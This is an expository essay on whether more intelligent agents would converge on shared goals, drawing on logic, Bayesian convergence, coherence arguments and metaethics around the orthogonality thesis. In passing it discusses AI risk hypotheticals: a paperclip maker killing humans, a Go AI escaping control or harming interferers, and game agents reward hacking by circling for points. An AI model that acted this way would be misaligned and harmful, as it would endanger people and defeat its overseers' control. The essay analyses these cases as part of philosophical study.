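Deduction works out what a set of premises already implies. A machine can derive Pythagoras' theorem from Euclid's axioms, and a machine a million times as fast can finish an eleven-and-a-half-day derivation in one second. But both start from the same axioms, so the slower machine could eventually reach every theorem the faster one reaches. In a hard search, where the number of candidate proofs doubles with each added line, a machine a billion times as fast can search proofs only about thirty lines longer in the same time, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

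In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a precise definition of what a person could calculate by following fixed rules with unlimited paper and patience. Turing's definition used an idealized machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The two definitions cover the same functions, and so do the other general definitions proposed since. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can compute. Nobody can prove it, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but the agreement between the definitions is good evidence for it. A faster computer takes the same kinds of steps in less time, so a slow computer with enough time and memory can compute every function that the faster one can.

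Turing also found well-defined questions that no program can answer in every case. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that applies this test to itself, runs forever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs forever". Whichever answer the test gives about the second program is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on speed, so it applies to a superintelligence running on any ordinary computer. It wouldn't apply to a physical device that could do more than a Turing machine, but nobody has built one, and such a device would only answer more mathematical questions.

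Speed still matters, because many human disagreements about what to do are really about consequences that nobody has had time to work out. A fast machine could settle a lot of them by deducing more from premises both sides already share.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check proofs. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931), in its modern form, is that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proved G, a computer could check that proof, so the system would also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore can't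 prove G, which makes G true. (In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a slightly more elaborate statement that can't be disproved either.) Adding G as an axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own.

Anyone who trusts the original axioms has a good reason to accept G, so equally good reasoners need not disagree about it. The continuum hypothesis is a better example of a question they could answer differently. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of each. He conjectured that no set has a size in between. Gödel later showed how to find, within any universe of sets that satisfies the standard axioms, a more restricted universe in which Cantor's conjecture is true. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed how to add real numbers to a universe of sets so that the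 conjecture is false. If the standard axioms are consistent, then, they remain consistent after adding either the hypothesis or its denial, so a machine listing proofs from the standard axioms would never settle the question, however fast or long it ran.

The two enlarged systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers, so their users would never disagree about a sum or about whether a particular program stops. That fits Minsky's expectation that alien minds would share our arithmetic. Some set theorists hope to find a further axiom that settles the hypothesis, and a superintelligence might find one that every mathematician thought natural. But that axiom would be a new premise, and the superintelligence couldn't justify it by a proof from the old ones.

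### Would one correct logic be enough?

Philosophers also disagree about the rules of inference. In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, and anything follows from a contradiction. Intuitionists accept an "or" statement only when there is a method for finding out which side is true, so they won't yet assert that the decimals of pi either contain a run of a thousand consecutive 7s or do not. Relevant logicians reject the rule about contradictions. If a company's records give two incompatible addresses for one customer, they see no reason to infer an unrelated claim, such as that Paris is in Spain.

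JC Beall and Greg Restall argued in their book *Logical Pluralism* (2006) that several of these logics are correct. An argument is valid, they hold, if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, but there is more than one good way to define a case. Taking cases to be complete and consistent worlds gives classical logic, taking them to be stages in the construction of a proof gives intuitionistic logic, and taking them to be situations that may be partial or contradictory gives relevant logic. Monists, who think that only one logic is correct, ask what a pluralist should believe when she knows that some premises are true and the conclusion follows in one of her logics but not in another. If she should believe the conclusion, the logic in which it follows seems to be the one that matters. The dispute is unresolved, but a capable machine wouldn't have to resolve it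 before doing its work, since it could represent several logics and use each where it was helpful.

Even if the monists are right and every superintelligence finds the one correct logic, that logic can't supply a final goal. A valid form of argument stays valid whatever its subject. "Either one ought to help strangers, or it is not the case that one ought to" is true by logic alone, and it remains true if we replace "help" with "harm". If "one ought to help strangers" were also true by logic alone, we could make the same replacement and conclude that one ought to harm them. An agent that already has goals can use logic to find that two of them conflict, or that a plan doesn't serve the goal it was meant for.

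A reasoner can also have the right premises and fail to draw the conclusion. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He won't accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then (E). When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps in his notebook, with several million to come.

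Adding premises does not help because the reasoner still has to draw the inference. A computer with the rules of logic saved in a text file will deduce nothing from them unless a program applies them. The same is true of goals. A machine could store "one ought to help strangers" among its beliefs and never act on it, just as Bostrom's vacuum cleaner never acts on its essay on human values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) applies this argument to physical machines. If a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument, an engineer could build an almost identical mind with an extra part that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. The switch would work however good the argument was. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds". He thinks people resist this because they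 imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that reads the machine's code and overrules it when the code is wrong. He says that removing all of a mind's assumptions would leave only a rock.

A reader objected in the comments that engineers could give an AI a great deal of information about what humans think is right and wrong, and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would be running as it judged, and where that code would come from. The reader answered that if we already knew, the AI wouldn't be smarter than us. That is partly fair, since a chess program finds moves that its programmers could not have found, but the programmers did choose what counts as winning. An AI that judges moral opinions also needs some standard for judging them, and a different standard could lead an equally clever AI to a different verdict.

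The transistor example proves less about morality than it may seem to, because it applies equally to arithmetic, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is a matter of taste. The same is true of Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds. Someone who believes in a super-logic can therefore make the narrower claim that certain arguments would persuade every *competent* mind. A defender of the orthogonality thesis then has to rely on the case of people making paperclips for pay.

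### Learning from the same evidence

Deduction can't reconcile reasoners who start from different premises, but evidence often can. Yudkowsky describes a reasoner who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Using Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of each colour, the reasoner gives the next ball a (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 chance of being red. Another mind could follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and get 2/7. It might be certain, for instance, that the barrel began with six balls of each colour, so that after five draws without replacement, two of the seven balls left are red.

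If the drawing continues, the mind that is certain there are exactly six red balls may turn out to be right. But if a seventh red ball appears, it has seen something it gave zero probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe next. A reasoner who had thought six of each color was very likely, but not certain, would have changed her mind.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins turned this into a theorem in 1962. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two agents' probabilities for an endless series of observations, and suppose that any event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. Then, with probability one according to $P$,

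$$\sup_E \left| P(E \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1,\ldots,x_n) \right| \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Here $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ are the observations both agents have made so far, and $E$ can be any event in the whole series. The left side is their largest remaining disagreement about any such event. So an agent with beliefs $P$ should be certain that her disagreements with the other agent about what they will observe will eventually shrink to nothing. If both agents give probability zero to exactly the same events, both should be certain of this.

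The condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin has exactly an 80% chance of landing heads, and another spreads her belief evenly over every chance from 0 to 100%. The first is certain that the long-run proportion of heads will be exactly 80%, while the second gives that value, like every other exact value, a probability of zero. They will never agree about that event, even though their predictions for the next toss will grow ever closer if the coin really does have an 80% chance of heads. The theorem also covers only what agents will observe, so two agents could agree in all their predictions and still disagree about what lies behind the observations.

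Even so, this is the best support for convergence. Capable machines that study the same world should come to agree about most testable claims, provided they don't start out dogmatic. Computing power helps because agents need it to work out what their theories predict and how well the evidence supports those theories. But agreement about the world needn't extend to goals unless evidence can also reveal moral facts.

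More computing power can even make agents act less alike. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and two agents can each choose either this coin or a fair one for the next toss. The first agent wants heads and thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the coin is the 80% kind. She gives it a 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 chance of landing heads, so she picks the fair coin. The second agent wants tails and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the coin is the 80% kind. He gives it a 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 chance of landing tails, so he picks the fair coin too. If more computing power let both agents work out which kind of coin it is, one would pick it and the other would pick the fair coin.

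Now they watch ten tosses of the coin and see eight heads. That result is far more likely if the coin is the 80% kind:

$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.2^8 \times 0.8^2} = 4^6 = 4096$$

The agent who wants heads began with odds of 1 to 4 that the coin was the 80% kind, and now has odds of 1024 to 1, a probability of about 0.9990. The agent who wants tails began with odds of 4 to 1 and now has odds of 16,384 to 1, or about 0.9999. Both now expect this coin to land heads about 80% of the time, so she picks it and he still picks the fair one. Both had picked the fair one when they disagreed about this coin.

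### Beliefs about what nobody has proved

A thinker with limited computing power is uncertain about mathematics as well as the world. It may have a program that calculates pi and still not know whether the trillionth decimal digit is a 7. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *logical induction*, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to such statements before anyone proves or refutes them.

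The method works like a betting market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, and its price is the probability the inductor gives the statement. The traders are computer programs, and new ones join over time. A theorem prover gradually produces proofs. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. So the inductor learns to set a price near 10 cents for digits it hasn't had time to calculate.

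With unlimited time, every price settles at a final value, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. Statements that the axioms prove end up at a dollar, statements they refute end up at zero, and statements they can neither prove nor refute end up strictly between the two. The continuum hypothesis is in the last group for an inductor that uses the standard axioms of set theory. Its final price depends on the details of the design, such as how much money each trader starts with, so two inductors could end up with the same price for every theorem but different prices for the hypothesis.

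An inductor has beliefs but no goals, so a designer who wanted it to act would have to give it a goal. She might try to avoid that by adding the word "worthwhile" to the inductor's language, with a few axioms governing the word, and letting the inductor work out what is worthwhile. More computation would remove contradictions from its beliefs about what is worthwhile. But if the axioms left some questions open, inductors of different designs could answer them differently without contradicting themselves.

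This counts against the diagonality thesis, the view that all goals converge as intelligence grows, but it doesn't fully support the orthogonality thesis either. An inductor can't generally tell in advance which statements are undecidable, so it keeps revising the probabilities it assigns to them, and each new proof may link an undecidable statement to a decidable one. As the obliqueness thesis would predict, it would be hard to separate a fixed part of the inductor that plays the role of values from a converging part that plays the role of beliefs.

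### Preferences that cost money

Consistency among preferences is the best candidate for a rational requirement on what an agent wants. The usual defence of it is the money-pump argument. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), set in 1955, a dean offers a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more, and gives the dean $20 to switch. He then pays another $20 for an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, he prefers the full professorship to that and pays a third $20. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

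A candidate who knew the offers in advance could protect himself. He would see that accepting the second trade would lead to the third, leaving him paying for the contract he began with. He prefers the assistant professorship to that outcome, so he would take the first trade and stop. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean now announces them all in advance. The candidate may first pay a small fee to keep the full professorship. If he declines, he may take the associate professorship. Accepting either offer ends the process. If he declines both, he chooses between the assistant professorship and the full professorship, with no fee for either.

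The candidate reasons backwards from the last stage, where he would choose the assistant professorship. At the middle stage he would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So at the start he is really choosing between paying the fee for the full professorship and ending up as an associate professor. He prefers the full professorship by more than the fee, so he pays. Because his preferences run in a circle, foresight leads him to pay for a post he knew all along he could have had for nothing by declining the first two offers.

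AI researchers have often concluded from such cases that a sufficiently advanced machine would act as if it maximized expected utility, because it wouldn't let itself lose things it values for nothing in return. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem links expected utility to four axioms and isn't about exploitation. One axiom is transitivity, which the candidate violates. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Independence requires that a preference for one lottery over another survive when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it, whatever the possible gain. Other results do concern exploitation, but Thornley points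 out that the Dutch book arguments constrain only degrees of belief, and that the complete class theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.

The money pumps themselves rely on further assumptions. Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps for every axiom except continuity, for which he offers something that falls just short. Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either one to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. But the dollar may well not change her mind, in which case she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

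She could be exploited through two trades that her preferences permit but don't require. She might trade the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg, and then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having traded away the egg, she would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If she can foresee the offers and her strict preferences are transitive, this policy never requires her to act against a preference, because she wouldn't have traded away the egg if everything she could end up with afterwards were worse.

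The disagreement is about whether a rational choice can depend on the past. Gustafsson assumes that it can depend only on what the agent can still get, and he argues that people who stick to earlier plans also face problems. Thornley's policy breaks Gustafsson's rule, since the woman's choice about the album depends on what she gave up for it. Once she has given up the egg, she behaves exactly as if she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar, so one can object that her gap has in effect closed. But it hasn't closed permanently, because on another day she might keep the egg. For a forecast about machines, it is enough that an engineer could build one that remembers what it turned down and acts accordingly, which seems easy. Some advanced agents could therefore avoid exploitation without having a utility function.

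Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even if an agent maximizes expected utility, an observer can't infer that it is trying to achieve anything, because any behaviour fits some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if every history of the world in which it twitches at each moment has a utility of 1 and all others have a utility of 0. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that any record of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

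The candidate in the dean's office could make the same move. He might say that he enjoys the trading, and that a full professorship he gets after three trades is a different outcome from one he simply keeps. His preferences would then not be circular. Gustafsson blocks this by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he holds that it is irrational to care whether one could have had the same thing for free. That is plausible for people and contracts, but it is a judgement about which things are worth caring about, so this version of the argument for coherence already assumes a small limit on the content of preferences.

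Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), replies that the arguments still matter despite Shah's point. Few real agents resemble the twitching robot. An agent that already cares somewhat about results, and notices that its preferences conflict, has a reason to resolve the conflict, and will then pursue some results more consistently. This is a sensible answer to Shah, but the force Grace describes acts only on agents that already care about results, and it starts from what they care about.

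The candidate's case shows how little such a force determines what an agent ends up wanting. He can break the circle by reversing any one of his three preferences. Reversing his preference for assistant over full professor gives the ranking full, associate, assistant. Reversing full over associate gives associate, assistant, full, and reversing associate over assistant gives assistant, full, associate. All three rankings are transitive, but each puts a different job first. Three candidates who began with the same circular preferences could therefore all become consistent and end up wanting different jobs. Coherence limits the form of an agent's preferences, at least if the agent cares about outcomes and has no policy like Thornley's to protect it, but it doesn't limit their content, except by excluding oddities such as caring whether one could have had the same contract for free.

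## Whether a better reasoner would discover values that bind it

Evidence leads reasoners to agree where there are facts for it to reveal. If it is a fact that cruelty is wrong, as it is a fact that the Earth is round, a better reasoner should be better at discovering this, and two superintelligences that studied ethics should end up agreeing. They might then want the same things, because both would know what is worth wanting.

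Popular versions of this idea often confuse facts about means with facts about ends. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, predicts that advanced minds will identify the same valuable things "through shared logic", and one of its main examples is the efficiency of hexagons. A honeycomb with hexagonal cells needs about 7% less wall than one with square cells of the same area, as any competent engineer can check. But an engineer who wanted to use as much wax as possible would do the same calculation and choose a different shape. Reasoning would lead engineers to agree about ends only if there were truths about what is worth doing and learning those truths changed what the engineers wanted.

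### Three premises

The serious version of the argument has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will find out which ones.
3. An agent that finds out what it ought to do will be motivated to do it.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent agent will be motivated to act morally. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

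If premise 1 is false, a superintelligence that makes paperclips has no universal moral truths to discover. Moral relativists reject this premise because they think, as *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) explains, that the truth of a moral judgement varies with the culture or the individual. Other anti-realists think there are no moral truths at all. If premise 2 is false, the truths exist but the machine may never learn them, just as no reasoner, however intelligent, could now work out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head. Moral sceptics take this view. If premise 3 is false, the machine learns that killing people is wrong and still kills them to make paperclips. Philosophers called externalists reject premise 3 because they think someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being at all reluctant to do it.

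Each premise has respectable support, but few philosophers seem to hold them all. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% of them accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism, the view behind premise 3. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

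Even if all three premises are true, superintelligences might not have the same goals. The motivation in premise 3 might be too weak to outweigh the agent's other motives. Häggström also points out that the true morality might leave some choices open, so different agents could choose differently. The argument also doesn't imply that the true morality is simple, since it could be a long list of duties with exceptions.

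### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The traditional objection to premise 3 is Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who wants gin and learns that her glass contains petrol will put it down, but only because she wants gin and doesn't want to be poisoned. In the same way, the belief that killing is wrong would stop an agent that already wanted to avoid doing wrong. The paperclip maker has no such desire, so the belief wouldn't stop it.

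Many philosophers reject Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate by themselves. Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if they are right. First, an agent might have a standing desire that outweighs the motivation its moral beliefs produce, as a smoker may sincerely believe that he ought to quit, feel some pull to do so, and still keep smoking. Second, an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Third, engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without having beliefs or desires, and a far more powerful search process might fill the world with paperclips in a similarly mindless way.

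The smoker comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks moral beliefs provide *some* motivation, which is all that most internalists claim. It doesn't answer someone who thinks, as Socrates did, that nobody who really knows what is good will choose anything else. Bostrom's reply to that view has to be that the agent might never fully understand the moral facts, perhaps because it lacks a faculty needed to do so. This is a little awkward, since a superintelligence is supposed to be better than us at nearly every intellectual task, and moral reasoning seems to be one of them.

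Dung argues, more convincingly, that premise 3 misuses internalism. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and write excellent papers about duty, yet be completely unmoved by any of it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that the professor isn't judging that he ought to keep his promises, perhaps because he only means that keeping promises is what other people call right. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what clever people will do. So a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and still kill everyone to make paperclips, and internalists would conclude only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement.

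A realist can reply that the professor lacks a piece of knowledge that a superintelligence would have. But on Dung's account, the professor lacks the right connection between his words and his motives, and no amount of intelligence is guaranteed to supply it. A realist who insists that enough intelligence always would supply it is making a claim about how minds work, and needs evidence for it. Many internalists hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither.

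Intuition can't replace that evidence. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) found that people take a machine's intelligence as a sign that it is both competent at ethics and motivated to act ethically. They regard this as a systematic bias that could distort how the public thinks about AI safety.

### Tuesday's pain

In that weaker view, being "rational" takes more than skill at prediction and planning. Parfit imagines a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and so prefers a painful operation on Tuesday to a milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is just a calendar label. He has no false beliefs that greater intelligence could correct. If he is irrational, as Parfit thought, it is because he responds badly to facts he already knows.

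Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, complicates this case with a version by the philosopher Sharon Street, whose agent is called Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she minds present pain on Tuesdays as much as anyone does, so she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan she has to outwit her future self, who will remember the whole plan, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense is bad at means-ends reasoning too, because an agent that wants its goals achieved should try to keep those goals, and hers change twice a week.

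Petersen is right about Hortense, but she could end the conflict in more than one way. She could start caring about future Tuesdays. A machine that could edit itself might instead use Monday to remove the distress it would otherwise feel on Tuesday, which would also make it consistent. Street describes another coherent case, a person who still feels pain on Tuesdays but isn't troubled by it. Planning well may require an agent to have the same attitude on Monday and on Tuesday, but it doesn't determine what that attitude is.

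### Does the case for AI risk use two senses of "intelligence"?

Müller and Cannon think this gap between intelligence and a richer rationality is a problem for people who worry about AI. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. This follows only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises. Müller and Cannon say that escaping our control would take general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and see it in a wider context, but that only instrumental intelligence can go with any goal.

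Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear AI suppose that it will look beyond the board and think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone who might interfere, but they never seem to suppose that it will think "keeping a promise is better than not keeping it". Müller and Cannon ask why it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

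Häggström replies that they need not stop there. The machine can consider any thought that a human can, but it won't accept the false ones, and a more intelligent machine is *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it accepts that killing all humans has "negative utility" depends on what that term means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, all else being equal. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the claim may well be true, and the machine can accept it while still caring only about Go.

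A Go-playing machine could also reflect on whether winning at Go is a good goal, but it would need a standard for comparing goals. Häggström gives the example of a paperclip maker that considers protecting ecosystems instead. Because it still wants only paperclips, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and its current goal is nearly always better. There are exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might offer to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. It might also threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip in sight if the paperclip maker refuses. The paperclip maker would then change its final goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

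The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which someone who accepts all three premises denies. His reply does show that Müller and Cannon haven't found a separate flaw in the case for AI risk. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could think about ethics, but their objection works only if those thoughts would change its goals, which is premise 3.

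People do revise their final goals, so one can also ask why a superintelligence would be less flexible. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may really be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. That isn't convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of a principle. He suggests more plausibly that reasoning and motivation may be mixed together in humans but not in machines, since engineers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward, including meaningless ones. Some programs meant to play a video game learned to go round in circles collecting points. Dung admits that nobody knows whether training with such arbitrary rewards could also produce general intelligence.

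The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that moral and general intelligence may be hard to separate in practice. According to Dung, he cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, and suggests that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. His view is close to Heylighen's view that evolved intelligence is full of values. Railton's claim is about what is likely, so the mere possibility of a clever paperclip maker doesn't refute it. But a confidence trickster has to notice who is lonely or frightened at least as carefully as a good nurse does, so noticing a morally relevant feature is different from caring about it in the right way.

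### A goal that has to be learned

Petersen thinks that most superintelligences would have to work out what their goals are, and that doing so would involve ethics. The instruction "maximize paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long or paperclips in a computer simulation. It also doesn't specify whether a paperclip still counts if the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. Programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its own goal.

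Discovering a new final goal by reasoning seems impossible, for a reason Petersen calls *Hume's dilemma*. If a machine changes its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think he has both changed his values and improved them. We could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is most of the task.

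Petersen therefore says that the learner's standard is overall coherence, which he considers too formal to be a goal. The machine would adjust its beliefs and goals until they all fitted together. He accepts that this isn't enough to make the machine ethical because, as Allan Gibbard objected to a similar view, a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Petersen's additional step starts from the fact that software is easy to copy, split and merge. The machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. It would also see that it is related to its designers as its descendants are related to it, and would interpret its goal in the light of what they wanted, which was presumably paperclips that someone could use. One designer might want revenge on a former employer, but her goals are connected to other people's, again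 with no sharp line between them. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is what ethical reasoning consists of.

The weakest step is from descendants to designers. An agent has a reason to care about its descendants' goals, because its descendants will carry out its plans, but it has no similar reason to care about its designer's goals unless its own goal refers to them. People, for example, use contraceptives even though they know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that favoured reproduction.

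Petersen could answer that natural selection has no intentions, and that a machine with an unfinished goal doesn't yet have grounds to dismiss its designers' wishes. That is a fair point about machines that learn their goals by consulting people. But someone has to build them to learn that way. A machine could also complete its goal coherently by another method, such as counting as a paperclip whatever is easiest to make.

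Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. His argument also wouldn't apply if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the dimensions, because the machine would have nothing left to learn. On his view, then, machines with the simplest goals are the least likely to be ethical.

### Moral truth compared with evolution and with science

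People often defend the orthogonality thesis by saying that we can easily imagine an extremely intelligent paperclip maximizer. In the blog post *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) replies that we can just as easily imagine an extremely intelligent being that reasons well about everything except evolution, which it denies. A few clever people are creationists, but nobody expects a superintelligence to be one, because we expect it to reason well in general. By the same reasoning, if there are moral truths, we should expect it to discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and that paperclips are not. The author puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%.

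This is a good objection to relying on what we can imagine, but the comparison itself is weaker. A machine that denied evolution would be worse at breeding wheat and would repeatedly fail to predict bacterial resistance, whereas one that was indifferent to suffering needn't get any prediction wrong. It could forecast what suffering people will do as accurately as anyone. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a superintelligence would also know things that nobody can observe, such as the truths of mathematics and the fact that there are no married bachelors. But errors in calculus make bridges fall down, and "married bachelor" is a contradiction, while a false moral view may not contradict anything.

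One reader of the post compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each of them coherent. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands towards one of the centres, but nothing marks the true one, so where the thinker ends up depends largely on where it began. Bentham's Bulldog disagreed, saying that reasoning can also let us grasp new truths. That may be so, but a machine that grasped a moral truth would only have a new belief. A better belief corrects the creationist, whose mistake is a false belief, but the paperclip maker might have no false beliefs to correct.

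The post opens with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a way to make people morally better. This doesn't follow for humans. Nearly all students already care about other people to some extent, so education doesn't have to create that concern and can instead teach them who is being hurt and how to help.

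David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge. He follows Karl Popper's critical rationalism, which holds that no knowledge is certain and that it grows when people guess at explanations and criticize them. Deutsch thinks this applies to ethics as much as to physics, and that all evil comes from a lack of knowledge. In his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he said that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines able to think about anything humans can, would be people, and that trying to shackle their thinking would be slavery. In his view, humans could argue with an AGI as they do with one another, and one cleverer than us would have better moral ideas. He therefore believes, according to the podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, that AGIs would be no more dangerous than humans.

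*Meta-ethics and AI* gives a more cautious version. If moral reflection is a search for truth, an agent can test its moral ideas against evidence about harm and rights and correct its errors. An AI capable of open reflection could then come to share some universal moral judgements with us, at least until machines greatly surpass us in moral ability.

It is hard to explain what makes a criticism count. A failed experiment gives anyone who wants a true theory a reason to give up the one that failed, but learning that a plan is cruel is a reason to drop it only for someone who doesn't want to be cruel. Humans mostly share that aversion, so they can often argue each other out of cruelty, but criticism hasn't always been enough. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) point out in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that many countries gave up slavery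 under pressure from Britain. Even if Deutsch is right that AGIs would be no worse than people, they could do a great deal of harm before finding better moral ideas, as people have. On whether aligning an AGI would enslave it, Häggström (2022) says in a discussion on his blog that an AGI with goals aligned to ours could still think anything that a human can.

### Where the true values might lead

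Suppose that all three premises are true and every superintelligence converges on the correct values. The philosopher Tim Mulgan explains why this might be bad for us in *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge is useful for almost any goal. As superintelligences try to understand the universe, they might discover a God, or some purpose for which the universe exists, and this might change what they want. The God they discover might have no interest in us, although we tend to assume that such a purpose would include our welfare. Machines that we had designed to be friendly might then realize that we don't matter.

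Mulgan suggests that trying to build friendly machines could leave us worse off than not trying. He thinks a machine can be reliably friendly only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals, pleasures and relationships, so it has to be a genuinely rational agent. But if Kant was right that the desires of rational agents converge, such machines would converge on values that might exclude us, and that a narrower machine might never discover. This argument depends on a long chain of assumptions, as Mulgan's cautious wording reflects, but it is enough to undermine the common belief that convergence on the truth would be safe.

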